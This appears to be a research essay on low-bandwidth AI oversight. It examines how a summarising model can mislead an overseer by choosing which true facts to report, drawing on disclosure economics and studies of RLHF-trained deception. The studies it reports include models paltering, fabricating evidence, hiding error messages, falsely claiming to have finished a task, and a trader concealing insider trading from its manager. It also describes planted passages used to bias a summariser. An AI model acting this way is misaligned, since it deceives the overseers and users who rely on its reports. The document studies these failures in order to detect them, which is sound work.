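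Dai later acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called his argument a reasonable objection but not a decisive one. The distinction between bad intentions and mistakes probably answers Dai's original claim that nobody can safely learn corrigibility, but the reply about steering still fails. A copy that omits the ambulance service because it sees no connection with the case is entirely corrigible in Christiano's sense, yet the overseer still reaches the wrong verdict. The scheme is meant to produce members who try to help, but the overseer also needs them to be good at recognising what matters, and dividing the task makes them worse at that.

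Christiano hoped that an AI with such limits could at least discuss them with its users and act cautiously. Dai doubted that a system that had improvised its way of learning someone's values would know its own limits. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors could be hard, but saw no reason to expect consistent overconfidence. With selective summaries, a copy's ability to report an omission may depend on the cause. It can report that it left out a detail for lack of room, but it won't know to mention a detail whose importance it never recognised.

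### How a group of good members can misbehave

Christiano described two ways a group might go wrong even if every member behaves well. In the first, some patterns of behaviour spread through the group more easily than others, and a pattern that spreads well might come to pursue goals nobody chose. A milder version of this seems likely with summaries, since copies will readily repeat a vivid detail like the falls at night, while the hour-long bus ride may drop out after a level or two. Christiano thought that applying security amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably solve the first problem, though he felt researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

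The second is the accidental optimisation described earlier, where one copy asks what the user's values are and another asks which behaviour is best according to them. Christiano's remedy was to have the second copy ask what it should do *given that* a certain description is its best guess about the user's values, because someone answering that question has a reason to check the guess with the user. He didn't think sensible people would get this right without training, and expected them to need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation cause trouble.

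Readers also misunderstood this example. Dai had assumed that a description of someone's values would include uncertainty about them, so he saw nothing wrong with the original question and thought Christiano was making a different point. Saunders misread the passage too, and Dai guessed that over 80 per cent of readers had done so. Dai and Saunders were among the proposal's most careful readers and had the whole post, whereas a copy in the tree would have only the question.

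### Tracing an error back through the tree

Dai asked how anyone would find and correct the mistake afterwards if the copies did leave out something important. When an ordinary neural network gives a bad translation, its training algorithm calculates how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it. In meta-execution the overseer stays the same, and the cause could lie anywhere in an enormous tree. Suppose the copies had to choose between two meanings of a sentence, estimated the likelihood of each with a large subtree, and chose wrongly. A human programmer would check whether each intermediate result looked sensible, but copies that see only fragments can't judge that.

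Saunders suggested starting from the corrected final answer and working down. At each step, a copy would ask how the answers to its sub-questions should have changed to make its own answer more correct, then repeat this for each sub-question. The search would visit each step in the tree only once, so it would take about as much work as the original computation, though it might need several rounds. Dai wondered what would happen when any of several changes could have fixed the answer. Christiano didn't expect to use such a method. He would add the failure to a store of past experience and rely on the system to account for it next time. He was wary of searching for whatever trees performed well, because that would bring back the usual dangers of machine learning.

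Saunders's method could in principle find an omission, since "mention the ambulance service" is a possible correction to an answer that listed only some facts. But the method starts from a corrected final answer, and only someone who has read the file can supply the correct verdict on the care home. Without that correction, a reviewer who inspects the tree step by step will find only true answers to reasonable questions.

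## What a reader can infer from a selective report

An overseer who finds nothing false in a summary can still ask why it includes these details and not others. Since about 1980, economists have worked out how much a reader can learn from that question. In their models, a sender knows some facts and wants the reader to act in a certain way. The sender may hold facts back but can't invent any, and the reader usually knows what the sender wants. In oversight, the compressor is the sender and the overseer is the reader.

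### When the sender could show everything

Suppose an inspector scores every care home in a county from 1 to 10, with equally many homes at each score. Each home can show families the certificate with its score or stay silent, and every home wants families to think well of it. If families assume that a silent home is average, at 5.5, then every home with a score of 6 or more gains by showing its certificate. The remaining silent homes average 3, so those with scores of 4 and 5 now gain by showing theirs. As this continues, the average score of the silent homes falls to 2 and then to 1.5, until only the homes with a score of 1 have no reason to show their certificates. Families can then work out every home's score, even if it stays silent.

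*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who earns commission on sales and has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each piece but can't misreport it. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer will assume that any withheld data is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year.

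*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) explains why the result is so strong in these early models. Whenever several types of sender stay silent together, at least one of them would rather reveal itself than have the reader group it with the rest, so their shared silence can't last. This requires every sender to want to push the reader's beliefs in the same direction. A customer dealing with a monopolist doesn't want to reveal how much she values the product, because the monopolist would charge her that amount. The paper also lists obstacles that other economists had found: the reader may not know whether the sender has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, or the reader may be naive.

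A compressor that always favours approval has a consistent bias, which is one condition for unravelling. But unravelling also requires that the compressor could have shown what it left out, and the overseer's low bandwidth prevents this.

### When only a few facts fit

The owner of a home with a score of 9 has no innocent reason to hide its certificate, but even an honest compressor must omit nine details out of twelve if it may send only three. Extreme scepticism is no longer useful here, because an overseer who assumed the worst about every missing detail would reject every proposal.

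*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) describes another version of Milgrom's model, in which the salesman can reveal only a fixed number of data points. He reports the ones most favourable to his case, so the buyer knows that the hidden data are no better than the worst of what he showed her.

This inference would help the overseer in the care home example, an unwary reader who added up three details as if they were a fair sample. A wary reader allows for the sender having chosen the details to persuade. Suppose a wary overseer knows that there are twelve details, thinks each weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and +4, and knows that the compressor favours closure. The message contains the fire-safety failure (+4), the falls (+3) and the monthly losses (+2). The other nine weights must then lie between −4 and +2, so the overseer expects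 them to average −1 and sum to −9. The wary overseer therefore expects all twelve weights to total zero, rather than the +9 that the unwary overseer calculated.

If the overseer knows the compressor wants to keep the home open, the same reasoning applies in reverse. The message contains two details of −3 and one of −2, so the other nine must lie between −2 and +4. They should sum to about +9, so the expected total is +1.

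The overseer's wariness has narrowed the gap between its two estimates, one from each compressor's message, from 17 points to one. But both estimates are far from the true total of −4, and an overseer who relied on the second would close a home that should stay open. The compressor has much less power over the verdict when the overseer allows for selection, but the overseer still lacks the facts that were left out.

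It also depends on being able to rank facts by how favourable they are. Milgrom calls one observation more favourable than another only if it leaves the reader more optimistic *whatever* she believed beforehand. In symbols, write f(x | θ) for the probability of observing x when the product's quality is θ. Then x is more favourable than y if

f(x | θ) / f(x | θ′) > f(y | θ) / f(y | θ′)

for every pair of qualities with θ higher than θ′. Moral details often don't behave like this. The care home's fire-safety grant, with its weight of zero, fits everything the wary overseer inferred about the hidden details, yet it cancels the +4 that the overseer had counted.

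### Two attributes, one of them hidden

*Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) provides a simple model that shows how much a buyer gains from being wary. The motivating application is online advertising, such as a ski resort that promotes family activities to parents and parties to younger users. A product has two attributes, which a buyer values at u₁ and u₂. The two values are independent draws from the same distribution, and the product is worth their sum to her. The seller can show her only one attribute, because attention and advertising space are limited. She buys if her estimate of the sum exceeds the value of her best alternative.

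The buyer sees one attribute's value, u. If the seller picked it at random, the buyer's best estimate of the total is u plus the average value of an attribute. An unwary buyer uses the same estimate even when the seller shows the higher value. A wary buyer knows that the hidden value is lower than u, so she adds only the average of the values below u.

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, if both values are uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer who sees the value u estimates the total as u + 1/2 if unwary and 3u/2 if wary. The averages and errors that follow are this report's own arithmetic. The higher value averages 2/3 and the lower averages 1/3, so the true total averages 1. When buyers see the higher value, the unwary estimate averages 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, which is 1/6 too high, and the wary estimate averages 3/2 × 2/3 = 1, which is correct.

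She is also more accurate than if the seller had picked an attribute at random, because the value she sees is an upper limit on the hidden one. After a random pick, the hidden value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so her mean squared error (the average squared gap between her estimate and the truth) is 1/12. When the seller always shows the higher value, u, the hidden value must lie between 0 and u, which gives an error of u²/12. Since u² averages 1/2, her overall mean squared error is 1/24, half as large as with a random pick.

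Hoffmann and colleagues show that this benefit to wary buyers extends to a large class of common distributions, including the normal and the exponential. With some distributions that have a thick lower tail, however, selection harms even a wary buyer if her alternative is good enough. When values are uniformly distributed, selection leads an unwary buyer to make more good purchases and more bad ones, and the gains and losses cancel exactly. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, she gains from selection when her alternative is better than the average product, because she would otherwise turn down too many good products, and she loses when it is worse. So an unwary reader with a demanding standard may be better off with a biased sender than with one who picks at random.

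The more attributes the seller hides, the less a wary reader gains from seeing the best ones rather than a random selection. With twelve uniform attributes, her mean squared error would be about 40 per cent lower if she saw the best three than if she saw three at random. With a hundred attributes, it would be only about 6 per cent lower. A compressor working from a long file is closer to the case with a hundred attributes.

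Her advantage also depends on knowing which way the seller selects. Suppose she thinks the seller is equally likely to show the higher value or the lower one, and she sees 0.9. There is a 90 per cent chance that this is the higher value, in which case the hidden one averages 0.45, and a 10 per cent chance that it is the lower value, in which case the hidden one averages 0.95. She therefore expects the hidden value to be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5. She would get 0.5 whatever value she saw, so her estimate is the same as the unwary one even though she knows the seller is selecting. If the seller always shows the higher value, she again overestimates the hidden one by 1/6 on average.

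Partial knowledge helps. A buyer who is 90 per cent sure that the seller shows the higher value, and is right, overestimates by only about 0.04. Being confidently wrong is much worse than not correcting at all:

| What the sender shows | What the reader assumes | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random value | Random value | 0 | 1/12 |
| Higher value | Random value | +1/6 | 1/12 |
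| Higher value | Higher value | 0 | 1/24 |
| Higher value | Higher or lower, equally likely | +1/6 | 1/12 |
| Random value | Higher value | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| Lower value | Higher value | −1/2 | 7/24 |

Sellers can't easily commit to stop selecting what they disclose. Hoffmann and colleagues show that, for any fixed buyer expectations, selective disclosure makes a purchase more likely. A seller whom buyers trust to disclose at random therefore has a reason to select in secret. Once buyers expect this and correct for it, some sellers do worse than if they could have committed to random disclosure.

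### One anecdote from a sender who has many

Milgrom's salesman cares only about his commission. Haghtalab and colleagues consider a sender who also wants the reader to know the truth, which might seem enough to keep her honest. In one of their examples, the unknown state of the world, θ, is how dangerous a disease is, and the reader must decide how often to wear a mask. The reader's ideal action is θ + M_R and the sender's is θ + M_S, where the two constants stand for personal preferences. If the reader takes action a, their losses are

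reader: (a − θ − M_R)²  sender: (a − θ − M_S)².

The sender has n anecdotes, each equal to θ plus random noise, and must send exactly one of them, unaltered. The reader has no other information about θ. Both sides know the preferences, the number of anecdotes and the distribution of the noise.

A reader who knows that the sender's anecdotes run too high by β on average subtracts β from what she hears. Her belief is then right on average, so the sender can't shift it. But if she subtracts only β, the sender would gain by choosing a slightly higher anecdote than she expects. She then has to subtract more, which tempts the sender to go higher still. The process stops only because extreme anecdotes are a poor guide to the truth, which hurts the sender too.

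Haghtalab and colleagues describe exactly where it stops. The sender aims at a point some distance r above her own best estimate of θ, and sends the anecdote nearest to that point. Because anecdotes become scarcer further from the truth, the nearest one tends to fall short of the target. In equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the average shortfall equals the difference in preferences:

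r − β = M_S − M_R.

A sender with a great many anecdotes almost always has one very close to any target near the middle, so the shortfall there is too small to match even a slight difference in preferences. The two can match only if the target lies far out, where anecdotes are rare. A well-informed sender who disagrees slightly with the reader will therefore send something close to her most extreme anecdote, even though she very probably has one that would reveal the truth almost perfectly.

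The reader's estimate of θ is less precise when the sender picks the highest anecdote instead of the one closest to θ. Suppose the sender knows θ and has 100 anecdotes, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If she sends the closest one, the reader's mean squared error is about 0.0003, using the approximation in *Communicating with Anecdotes*. If she sends the highest one, the error is about 0.18, nearly 600 times as large, even when the reader corrects for the selection perfectly.

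That is still better than one anecdote picked at random, which would give an error of 1. With normal noise, the reader should prefer a sufficiently well-informed sender, however far apart their preferences are. This does not hold for Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often. The highest of a vast number of Laplace anecdotes leaves an error of about 1.6 after correction. A like-minded sender who knows θ and sends whichever of two anecdotes is closer to it leaves an error of 0.5. The reader would then learn more from this sender than from an expert with many anecdotes and very different preferences.

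Slanting her selection doesn't help the sender in equilibrium. Her expected loss is the imprecision of her anecdote plus the squared difference between her preferences and the reader's, and slanting only increases the imprecision. If she could commit to a rule, as a newspaper might by building a reputation, she would choose the one that informs the reader best, however much their preferences differ. With many anecdotes and a well-behaved, single-peaked distribution of noise, that rule is to send the anecdote closest to her own best estimate. With few anecdotes, a different rule can be better. For example, with three anecdotes and uniform noise, a sender with no other information does better by sometimes sending an extreme one.

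This is encouraging for oversight, since a binding rule could make a compressor informative even if its aims differ from the overseer's. But the representative anecdote exists because every anecdote measures the same quantity. The details about the care home concern different things, so no single detail is close to an average of fire safety, frailty and the residents' wishes. A rule for value judgments would need to define a representative selection in some other way.

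### When nobody knows how much the sender has

Readers often don't know how many facts a sender had to choose from. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study a sender who can keep producing new evidence in private, such as a drug company that registers one trial publicly and can then run others, publishing only the results it likes.

If the reader knows that the company can run at most five extra trials, the company can prove it is hiding nothing by running five trials that are bound to be uninformative and publishing all five. If she doesn't know the maximum, she can always suspect that the company ran another trial and hid it.

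In one example, a reader has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. She takes the action worth 0 if she thinks the probability of a good state is below 1/3, the one worth 3 if it is above 2/3, and the one worth 2 in between. Suppose a public trial leaves her at 1/2, so the sender gets 2. The sender can then privately run a conclusive test and publish the result only if it is good. The sender now gets 3 in the good state and, if the reader treats silence as neutral, still gets 2 in the bad one. A reader who suspects this has reason to take silence as evidence of the bad state, so the public trial no longer leaves her at 1/2.

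Dai and colleagues prove that when the reader is uncertain enough about how many tests are possible, a sender who could gain in this way does worse than one who could promise to run no further tests. If the reader is nearly sure of the number, there are equilibria in which the sender loses almost nothing. An honest compressor might therefore want to prove that it has held nothing back, but to do so it must disclose as many results as it could possibly have obtained. A compressor limited to three details can't do this for a file of twelve, even if the overseer knows the file has exactly twelve.

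### Selection along a chain

In the tree of copies that Christiano proposed, facts may pass through many of them before they reach the overseer. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) shows that making each step more reliable, so that fewer details get lost, can make that step more selective.

In one model, each member of a chain learns one new fact about whether the state of the world is good or bad. With probability δ, the member also receives whatever the previous member passed on. Each member then chooses which facts to pass to the next, aiming to make that person as optimistic as possible. For example, a parent who wants a child to believe that hard work pays might tell the child some family stories but not others.

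The members do not pass on every fact that favours the good state. The next member knows that unfavourable facts probably turned up between the favourable ones and that somebody concealed them. Each extra favourable fact is good news in itself, but it also reveals one more gap in which someone may have hidden bad news. When transmission is reliable, few facts are lost by accident, so the reader expects these gaps to contain more hidden facts. A mildly favourable fact then makes the reader more pessimistic overall, so the sender drops it.

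Suppose a strongly favourable fact turns up 20 per cent of the time in the good state and 5 per cent in the bad one, a mildly favourable fact turns up 40 and 30 per cent of the time respectively, and an unfavourable fact turns up the rest of the time. Under their formula, members who follow a fixed rule about which kinds of fact to pass on can be willing to pass on the mildly favourable fact only if δ is at most 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Above that level, they pass on at most the strongly favourable fact.

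Antić and Pei find that, as δ approaches 1, members conceal everything except the most favourable kind of fact. This remains true if each member may pass on only a limited number of facts, as a low-bandwidth scheme would require. The model has many equilibria, and the result covers only those that satisfy one of two extra conditions. These conditions exclude strange cases, such as a reader who becomes more pessimistic on hearing better news.

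The evidence that reaches the reader becomes more one-sided, but she doesn't necessarily learn less. In the most informative equilibrium with a fixed rule, she learns more as δ rises, because she understands the selection and more of the strong facts reach her. The model assumes that every member tries to persuade the next. Christiano's copies are supposed to be helpful, so the finding would apply to his tree only if training had made them favour a particular verdict.

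### What an overseer would need to know

In all these models, a reader who corrects successfully for selective reporting knows what the sender wants and roughly how many facts the sender had to choose from. An overseer can't assume she knows either when the compressor is a trained system whose tendencies its designers may not understand.

A reader can sometimes infer the compressor's aim from the message. Three details that all support closing the care home suggest that the compressor favours closure. The compressor can disguise this by replacing the monthly losses with the residents' frailty. The message then looks fair, and an unwary overseer still approves the closure.

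An overseer who knows the compressor's aim also needs to know how much it held back. With normal noise, the highest of 10 anecdotes lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the truth on average, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. An overseer who corrects for 10 when the compressor had 1,000 will therefore overestimate by about 1.7 standard deviations. In this case, if the correction stays fixed, the overestimate grows as the compressor reads more material.

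Ordinary readers can check facts or listen to a rival sender, and regulators can limit a sender's discretion, an idea Haghtalab and colleagues trace to Fishman and Hagerty. A low-bandwidth overseer has only the message, so it must rely on inference. This is difficult because the overseer amounts to a lookup table, which can correct for selection only if the people who filled it in built in the correction. In the two-attribute model, a table for an unwary reader would list 1.3 next to a shown value of 0.8, and a table for a wary reader would list 1.2. The overseer can't tell from the message which entry is right, because that depends on how the compressor chose which value to show.

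People who fill in the table by answering each message on its merits will produce the unwary version. Testers who check the table the same way may even reject the wary version as faulty, because they would see an overseer receive three good reasons to close a home and decline to close it.

A correction also goes out of date when engineers retrain the compressor. Suppose they build the wary table for a compressor that always shows the higher value, then retrain it to pick a value at random. The overseer still corrects for the old bias, so it underestimates the total by 1/4 on average, and its mean squared error rises from 1/24 to 1/6. People would have to go through the whole table again to fix this.

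## What makes a compressor select in a biased way

An overseer can correct for biased selection only if it knows the direction of the bias, which depends on its cause. The compressor may fail to identify which details matter. Its training may have rewarded it for winning approval. Or it may be pursuing its own aim or an attacker's, perhaps because something in the source material corrupted it.

One way to see the difference is to give the compressor the care-home file twice and reverse the proposal the second time:

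| Cause of the bias | Proposal: close the home | Proposal: keep the home open |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what matters | A mixture of details | A similar mixture |
| Reward for approval | Fire safety, falls, losses | Frailty, request to stay, relatives' visits |
| An aim of closing the home | Fire safety, falls, losses | Fire safety, falls, losses |

When a compressor picks three details at random, the overseer approves closing the home 34 per cent of the time and keeping it open 57 per cent of the time. The compressor makes plenty of mistakes, but its choice of details doesn't depend on which option is proposed.

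Ignorance can also produce a summary that favours one side. A compressor that mistakes vivid details for important ones will report the falls at night under either proposal, so its summary of this file will seem to favour closing the home. But in other files the vivid details will favour the other side, so these errors should not consistently favour one verdict over many cases.

### How a reward for approval changes the message

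Suppose engineers start with the compressor that picks at random, keep the 34 per cent of its messages that win approval for closure, and train it to imitate those. The fire-safety failure appears in 25 per cent of the original messages but in 51 per cent of the kept ones, while mentions of the residents' frailty drop from 25 per cent to 9 per cent. A compressor that imitated the kept messages perfectly would win approval every time.

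Even a weak version of this has a large effect. If the compressor drafts two random messages and sends one that will win approval whenever either would, its success rate rises from 34 to 56 per cent. With four drafts it reaches 81 per cent, and with eight, 96. Every message is still true, and the procedure involves no intention to close the home. A low-bandwidth overseer also makes such training easier, because it always responds to a given message in the same way.

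Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a related result about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training models on people's judgments of their outputs. Write J(π) for how good a way of behaving, π, really is on average, and J_obs(π) for how good it looks to a person who sees only part of what happened. The gap between them is

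J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π),

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the person overestimates the behaviour and E⁻ the average amount by which the person underestimates it. RLHF that ignores the person's limited view favours whatever behaviour has the highest J_obs. If that behaviour isn't really the best, it looks better than the best one and is worse, so its gap must be larger. It must therefore produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

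Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who sees a clean log and isn't suspicious enough gives the agent good marks, so it learns to hide errors. They call this "deceptive inflation". The other outcome, "overjustification", is sacrificing too much to make a good impression, as when a student spends a whole meeting with a supervisor going over last week's work.

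The proof does not cover the case where the AI itself reports to the person, which is the compressor's situation and probably a worse one. The incentive also disappears if the person knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about it, which are the same demanding requirements that the wary reader must meet.

### Experiments that vary the training

Before 2024, most studies of misleading models induced the behaviour on purpose. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would produce it. They had 35 people judge a model's answers to questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The judges had the passage but only three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the argument that came with each answer.

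On a sample of 250 questions, the judges accepted 41.0 per cent of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 per cent after it. When the reward came from public ratings of chatbots instead, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. In a programming version with ten students, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. The accuracy of the models' answers and programs barely improved.

Some of the arguments contained invented evidence. Others quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, so even judges who checked the quotations had trouble catching them. Wen and colleagues analysed these arguments through examples, so their study doesn't show how much of the effect came from selection. Models they trained on true correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong. The misleading arguments therefore resulted from what the reward measured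 rather than from training itself.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counts selective truths separately. It uses the word "paltering" for literally true statements that mislead, such as praising an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. In the main test, an AI shopping assistant knows some or all of eight attributes of each product, while the customer can see only the price. Across 1,200 scenarios, RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8 per cent and the share of perfect satisfaction ratings by 48 per cent.

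Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, also became more harmful. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each of four kinds of misleading language reduced the value of the customer's decision. The reduction from paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it, which made paltering the most harmful of the four. The reduction from unsupported claims hardly changed (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

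These results call for some caution. On two broader sets of tests, paltering rose by only 7.9 and 4.1 per cent. Another language model did the labelling. It matched the majority human view 70 to 90 per cent of the time, but people who labelled the same kind of material agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The trained models were small and are now several generations old. Training also produced many outright falsehoods. When one model had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8 per cent of cases before RLHF and 67.9 per cent after.

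El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used almost the same procedure as the care-home example. Two models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained the models on the winning messages. After training, harmful behavior increased in nine of ten combinations of a model and a type of harm, such as disinformation or misrepresentation.

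Misrepresentation in the sales pitches stayed rare. In one model it rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, yet real people preferred the trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. That increase is far too small to explain the preference, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better style or a more flattering choice of true details. El and Zou didn't measure how the models chose details, and a check for false statements would miss a biased choice.

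Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to a compressor with a fixed file, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They used records of 1,221 trials at London's Old Bailey, keeping 100 for testing. A model playing the prosecutor had a list of evidence and three turns to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

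The smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised a stubborn juror's probability from a starting point of 10 per cent by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after it. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor was supposed to choose from the evidence, but inventing claims could also raise its reward, so training pushed it towards invention as well.

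Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for each of eleven misaligned strategies, including false information, threats and misrepresentation of the evidence. This cut the use of these strategies by more than half but also reduced persuasiveness. Plain omission isn't one of the eleven, so a prosecutor could leave out every fact that helped the defendant without necessarily being penalized. Low-bandwidth oversight might have a similar effect, because if designers manage to rule out false messages, selection is the main way left to earn the reward. No experiment here tested whether omissions increase when falsehoods are penalized.

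### When the compressor has a motive

A model can also acquire a motive without further training, from its instructions or from material it reads while working. Liang and colleagues asked assistants to serve both a user and an institution whose interests conflicted. This increased all four kinds of misleading language, and paltering by GPT-4o-mini rose by 9.7 per cent.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated workplace in which AI agents divide up tasks for their employees. Two agents learn from private messages that their employees refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, because of harassment. The two agents must keep this confidential while another agent presses them for reasons, but no one tells them to deceive anybody.

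Taraz and colleagues found that 135 of 140 agents built on seven openly available models tried to avoid the task with Bob. Of these, 66 misled the others using only true statements, for instance by presenting a real but minor consideration as the deciding one. Another 41 made false claims, and 28 did neither. Only eight of the 41 made something up entirely, while most drew a false conclusion from real facts. These proportions may not carry over to other settings, because the study used only one scenario and the two agents in each run influenced each other. But the results show that agents with something to hide can rely on selection more than on lies.

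In a second version of the experiment, one agent could agree to a colleague's request for help at four o'clock and then cite that commitment as the reason its employee couldn't attend Bob's meeting. The commitment was real, but the agent didn't mention that it could be moved. GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in eight of ten runs. In a control that removed the motive for avoiding Bob and kept everything else the same, the agents usually asked to move the commitment. The omitted fact cancels the reason given for missing the meeting, much as the grant for fire-safety repairs cancels a reason in the care-home example.

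### The compressor reads what the overseer may not

Limiting the overseer to short messages protects it from dangerous material, but the compressor still has to read that material. An attacker who can't get a corrupting message to the overseer can try to corrupt the compressor, which has no comparable limit on what it reads.

Suppose the care home's owner plants a passage in the file that makes the compressor favour closure. The compressor sends the overseer the three strongest details for closure, all of them true and permitted, but not the passage. The owner gets the closure verdict even though the message limit worked as designed.

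Christiano proposed splitting the file among copies of the compressor, which would limit how much of an attack each copy sees but also give each copy less context. The simpler and more common arrangement, in which one model reads a long file and summarises it, lacks this protection.

*Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested 72 attacks against a Gemini model and found that marking which parts of the file come from untrustworthy sources, then letting the model judge them, worked less well than enforcing a rule about whose claims may count. The model would repeat the label and then reason from the claim as if it were established. The paper also cites a separate measurement of planted instructions, in which attacks succeeded 24.6 per cent of the time when the text was rewritten and 25.4 per cent when it was not. Summarising is partly rewriting, so putting a file into the compressor's own words may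 not make it safe. Neither result concerns summaries written for an overseer, and it remains unclear how often a planted passage would change which true details the compressor keeps.

### Telling the causes apart

An observer can test for ignorance by supplying the missing knowledge. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), a model playing a search game sometimes declared that it had finished when it hadn't. Adding one sentence that explained what counted as finishing reduced these false declarations from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. This was partly because the model stopped early much less often, and the experiment covered only one system. Still, the result suggests that what looked like dishonesty was largely a misunderstanding. An observer could test a compressor the same way, by explaining why the ambulance service or the grant matters and checking whether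 the compressor starts to mention it.

Another approach is to check beforehand what the model knows. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for 18 models in 112 customer-service cases where the company owes the customer something it would rather deny. It also separates lies the model is instructed to tell from lies that arise from the incentive alone. The rate of incentive-only lies varied a good deal between model families, and training aimed at honesty reduced it.

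Training can make it harder to tell whether a compressor doesn't know something or isn't reporting it. Liang and colleagues found that their models mostly kept track of the truth after RLHF but became less committed to reporting it. Wei and colleagues found that their models got worse at recognising fabricated claims as training went on, especially when asked in the role of prosecutor. A compressor could therefore be ignorant because its training rewarded approval. But when Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutor to spot fabrications, it learned to do so almost perfectly and still used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

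A more direct test changes the motive while keeping the facts fixed, as in the control with the four o'clock commitment. Reversing the care-home proposal does the same for a compressor trained on approval. A compressor with a settled aim might recognise such a test and behave well during it, so finding no bias is weaker evidence than finding some.

Researchers can sometimes read a model's written reasoning. *When Agents Collude* (2026) describes an AI trader that acted on inside information and, in its private reasoning, planned to report the trade while "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information". This is about as explicit as evidence of purpose gets, but the trader went beyond omission and falsely told its manager that it had relied solely on public data.

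The reasoning is usually less clear. Taraz and colleagues found 20 agents that recognised a claim as false before making it. Eighteen then argued themselves out of the doubt, and twelve ended up treating the claim as true. The researchers leave intent out of their definition of deception, partly because written reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer. Many companies also hide their models' raw reasoning.

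Detectors that read a model's internal activity may also miss deception that nobody intended to train into the model. Wen and colleagues tested one that worked very well on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead through ordinary RLHF.

That leaves the pattern of omissions as evidence of bias. Suppose a tester collects files in which approval and rejection are right equally often, and finds 20 wrong verdicts, 18 of them approvals. If errors were equally likely to go either way, at least 18 approvals would occur in only about one in 5,000 such samples. The mix of files matters because when the right verdict is rejection, as in the care-home case, any wrong verdict must be an approval.

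A bias this consistent is good evidence that something has selected for approval. But the selection could have happened in training, as it did when the engineers kept only the winning messages, or before the compressor received the file, if the care home's owner chose what went into it. It could also come from an instruction to "make the case" for each proposal, and an intention to deceive would produce the same 18 out of 20.

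Engineers can narrow down the cause by giving the compressor a fair file and neutral instructions, and retraining it with a reward for correct verdicts by the overseer. If the bias disappears, the old reward was probably responsible, although retraining might also have removed an aim or taught the compressor to hide it. If the bias persists, an aim or an attack becomes more likely, but the engineers might not have trained for long enough.

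## What language-model summaries omit and how decisions change

A model that summarizes documents can change the reader's decision even when it has nothing to gain from the outcome. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with financial documents. The study used 300 passages from large American companies' quarterly filings, in which managers discuss results, and 297 transcripts of such companies' earnings calls, in which managers talk to investors. A language model compressed each document into exactly 20 bullet points, each containing one fact. It was told to keep the most material facts and omit the rest, which left about 4 per cent of the text.

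Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, made the decisions. Each read either a full document or its summary and estimated the probability that the company's shares would lose more than 5 per cent over the next quarter, gain more than 5 per cent, or do neither. If the summary changed which outcome was most probable, the researchers counted a flip. They also measured smaller shifts by taking half the total change in the three probabilities:

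d = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + |p₃ − q₃|),

where the p's are the probabilities after the full document and the q's are those after the summary. A reader who moves from 20, 50 and 30 per cent to 20, 30 and 50 per cent has shifted by 0.2 and has also flipped.

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full documents. Rereading flipped 7.0 per cent of decisions on filings and 5.7 per cent of those on calls. Summaries by GPT-5.4 mini flipped 31.5 per cent of decisions on filings and 24.9 per cent of those on calls, and the average shift in probability roughly tripled. Summaries from all four models tested as compressors caused more than twice as many flips as rereading did.

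Forecasting a share price isn't a value judgment, but the reader does have to weigh reasons on both sides, as in the care-home example. These readers were also unwary, partly by design. They were told to use only the evidence in front of them and that the text might be a summary, but not how the facts had been chosen.

### Facts that lose their caveats

To find out what the summaries omitted, Lee and colleagues had a model split each document into single facts and label them. "Headline" facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in sales. "Context" facts affect how to read a headline, for instance by showing that one unusual order caused the rise. Everything else was boilerplate. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in their summaries. Summaries of earnings calls lost less context, because the transcripts are shorter and more of their facts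 fit.

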